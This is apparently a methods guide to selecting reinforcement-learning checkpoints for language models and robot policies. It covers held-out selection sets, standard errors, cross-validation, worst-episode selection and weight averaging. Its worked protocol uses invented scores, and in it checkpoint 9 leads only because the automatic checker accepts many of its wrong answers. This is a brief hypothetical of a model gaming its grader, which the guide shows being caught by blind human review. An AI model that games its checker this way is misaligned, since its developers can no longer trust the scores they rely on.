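It is safer to write down the rule for choosing a checkpoint before training, because a developer who has already seen the scores can easily find a reason to prefer the rule that makes the results look best. The rule should state the measure, the test questions, which checkpoints are eligible and how to break ties.

Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol for their commonsense experiment before training the 12 models, and they finished choosing checkpoints before running any of the final test questions. Most of their math results come from reanalyzing runs they already had, so the commonsense experiment is a useful independent check.

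Any question that influences the choice belongs to the selection set, including questions used to tune the selection rule. The reported score should come from other questions. If the developer switches checkpoints because of that score, those questions become part of the selection set too.

Rewording a question does not make it new. One of the math selection sets had 313 examples but only 229 original questions, because some examples were variants of the same question. Chang and colleagues therefore kept all variants of a question together when they separated the selection data from the training data. The same precaution applies when a developer separates the data used to choose a checkpoint from the data used to report its results.

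### How many questions or episodes are enough?

Small tests can rank the candidates incorrectly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples increased from 36 to 500.

The number of questions a developer needs depends on the size of the difference that matters. If two checkpoints answer the same n questions and one is right where the other is wrong on a share d of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about

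√(d / n)

The table assumes that they differ in this way on 20% of the questions.

| Questions | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 36 | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points |

With 500 questions, a 2-point lead could easily be luck. Using the same questions for both checkpoints makes the standard error much smaller. If each answered its own set of 500 and both were right about half the time, it would be 3.2 points instead of 2.0.

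Asking the same question many times helps less than adding new questions. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* uses 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and averages 16 attempts at each. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make the 30 problems more representative. AIME is one of three benchmarks in the math average, so one problem that goes from never solved to always solved raises that average by 1.1 points. That is as large as the difference between the two methods, which disappeared when they were compared at the fixed number of steps.

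For robots, the equivalent is to test every policy from the same starting positions. Stable-Baselines3 normally draws new positions for each test, which adds noise to the comparison, so Echevarrieta and colleagues changed this default. They also found that tasks differ greatly in how many positions they need. For Hopper, five positions ranked the policies almost as 500 did, with a correlation usually above 0.95. LunarLander needed about 250 for the same reliability, perhaps because its policies were often similar in quality.

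### Cross-validation, several seeds and the full curve

When questions are scarce, cross-validation lets the developer use each one for both selection and testing, but never in the same round. Suppose there are 500 questions, split into five groups of 100. The developer chooses the best checkpoint on four groups, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The average of the five test scores estimates how well the selection rule works. The developer then makes the final choice using all 500 questions.

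This estimate describes the rule, not the checkpoint it finally chooses. The five rounds also show how stable the choice is. If the rule picks a different checkpoint in each round, the developer can't reliably distinguish the best checkpoints with these questions. A developer who compares several selection rules this way and keeps the best one still needs new questions for the final report, because choosing among rules also favors lucky results.

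Judging a training method or a selection rule requires several training runs. In the math experiments by Chang and colleagues, the checkpoint chosen by score did better on average than the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 training setups and worse in the other 10. A researcher who tried only one setup could have reached either conclusion.

To compare training methods, the developer should apply the same selection rule to every seed and average the scores of the chosen checkpoints. If five seeds give 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, the method's result is 60. The checkpoint that scored 62 may be the right one to deploy, but choosing it from the five is an extra round of selection, so it needs a fresh test.

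A report of the chosen checkpoint's score should also include the last checkpoint's score and the full curve of scores. A single high point between two low ones suggests luck or a fragile policy, while a broad peak suggests the neighboring checkpoints would do about as well. The curve can also show that training went on too long. In 15 of the 21 combinations of task and phase that Echevarrieta and colleagues studied, the run had typically reached the last policy's level within the first three-quarters of training.

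### Choosing by the worst episode

TD7, the algorithm in *For SALE*, compares policies by their lowest return over several episodes rather than their average return. Unlike PPO, TD7 learns from a store of past experience, but the same criterion would work with PPO.

In the earlier example, ten steady checkpoints always return 3,500, and ten erratic ones return 4,000 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The table shows the chance that the selected checkpoint is erratic.

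| Episodes per checkpoint | Choosing by average | Choosing by minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |
| 50 | 66% | Almost zero |

In this example, using the minimum helps a lot with 20 episodes but doesn't help with five, because both rules choose an erratic checkpoint if it doesn't fail in any of those five.

Under the minimum rule, one rare failure can rule out an excellent policy. Suppose a policy returns 5,000 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1%. It has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 episodes, and if it does, the rule would select a policy that always returns 3,500 instead. That choice may be right for a robot that could injure someone but wrong for a video game.

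Choosing by the minimum can also save time, because testing can stop as soon as one episode falls below the current checkpoint's score. TD7 uses its training episodes for these tests and keeps the policy fixed while they run. In TD7's experiments, even 20 or more episodes per test did not hurt the final policy, but long tests slowed early learning because an outdated policy was collecting the data. TD7 therefore begins with shorter tests.

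### Choosing by uncertain questions or by agreement

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose checkpoints without running extra tests. The method ranks the training questions from the 100 steps before a checkpoint by the model's uncertainty, measured by how little probability it gave to the words of its own answers. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on the most uncertain few percent. With eight questions per step, the top 3% is 24 questions.

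The method is based on the idea that easy questions can hide differences between checkpoints. The team tested it on three small language models, three training datasets and four math benchmarks. They report that it found the best checkpoint in 20 of 36 comparisons, while keeping the last checkpoint did so in 7.

This is promising, but some of the differences are tiny. One of the larger gains was on a short competition test, where the method scored 56.7% and the next best rule scored 52.5%, a difference of about two problems. The team also used one of the four benchmarks to decide what share of questions to count as uncertain, so that benchmark is not an independent test.

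The method saves computation but relies on the training reward, so it can't detect a flaw in that reward. It also scores the policies just before the checkpoint rather than the checkpoint itself, so a checkpoint ruined by the latest update could still get a good score.

Another criterion is useful when nobody has labeled the questions with correct answers. Chang and colleagues collected every checkpoint's answer to each question and chose the checkpoint that most often gave the most common answer. The gains over the last checkpoint were 0.15 points in math and 0.12 in commonsense, with both intervals including zero. The criterion fails if most checkpoints make the same mistake. After an early collapse, for example, the most common answer could be the collapsed policy's.

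### Averaging neighboring weights

A developer can also average the weights of several neighboring checkpoints instead of choosing one. This makes the most sense when the policy is moving randomly around a good solution. If four checkpoints miss that solution in independent directions by about the same distance, their average is typically half as far away. Averaging also means the developer doesn't have to rely on one checkpoint's score, which may have been lucky. It may reduce fragility too. In experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, quantization degraded averaged language models less, though they did not test PPO.

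But averaging can produce a bad policy from good ones. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of −1 and −1. Averaging these two solutions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the output is 0. Neighboring checkpoints are less likely to differ this much, but including one from after a collapse could still damage the average.

The average is a new policy, so the developer has to test it like any other candidate.

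### A protocol for 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a language model on math problems for 2,000 steps, using an automatic checker to grade its answers, and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The developer also has 3,500 questions that the model has not trained on. All scores below are invented.

1. **Before training**, the developer divides the questions into sets of 500, 2,000 and 1,000, keeping reworded versions of a question in the same set. The developer also writes down the rules in the next three steps.
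2. **Screening.** All 20 checkpoints answer the same 500 questions. The three with the highest scores go to the next step together with the last checkpoint.
3. **Selection.** These four answer the 2,000 questions in the form that users will get, such as after quantization. Reviewers then read 200 randomly chosen accepted answers from each checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, and count how many are wrong. The corrected score is the share of answers that the checker accepts, times the share of accepted answers that the reviewers find right. The highest corrected score wins, but if it leads the last checkpoint by less than 3 points, the developer keeps the last one.
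4. **Reporting.** The winner and the last checkpoint answer the remaining 1,000 questions, and reviewers again check 200 accepted answers from each. The developer makes no further choice after seeing these results.

The table shows how steps 2 and 3 might turn out.

| Checkpoint | Score on 500 questions | Score on 2,000 questions | Accepted answers that are wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
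| 9 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 10% | 51.1 |
| 12 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 3% | 54.3 |
| 14 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 3% | 53.3 |
| 20 (last) | 52.2 | 51.6 | 3% | 50.1 |

Checkpoint 9 has the highest score on both sets of questions, but the reviewers find that the checker accepts many of its wrong answers. After correcting for this, checkpoint 12 scores highest, 4.2 points above the last checkpoint. The standard error of that lead is about 1.4 points, including the uncertainty from reviewing only 200 answers. Checkpoint 12's lead over checkpoint 14 is too small to be reliable, so either would be a reasonable choice.

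The 3-point threshold is a little over two standard errors. It sometimes means missing a small real improvement, but it avoids switching to a checkpoint that may have scored higher through luck or a trick that the reviewers missed. A developer who cares only about average performance could leave the threshold out.

On the last 1,000 questions, checkpoint 12 might get a corrected score of 53.9 and the final checkpoint 50.2. The developer would report both scores, the 3.7-point lead (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 7.0), and the full curve from the screening step.

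The whole procedure takes 20,000 model answers and 1,200 human reviews. Testing all 20 checkpoints on the first 2,500 questions would take 50,000 answers before any final test.
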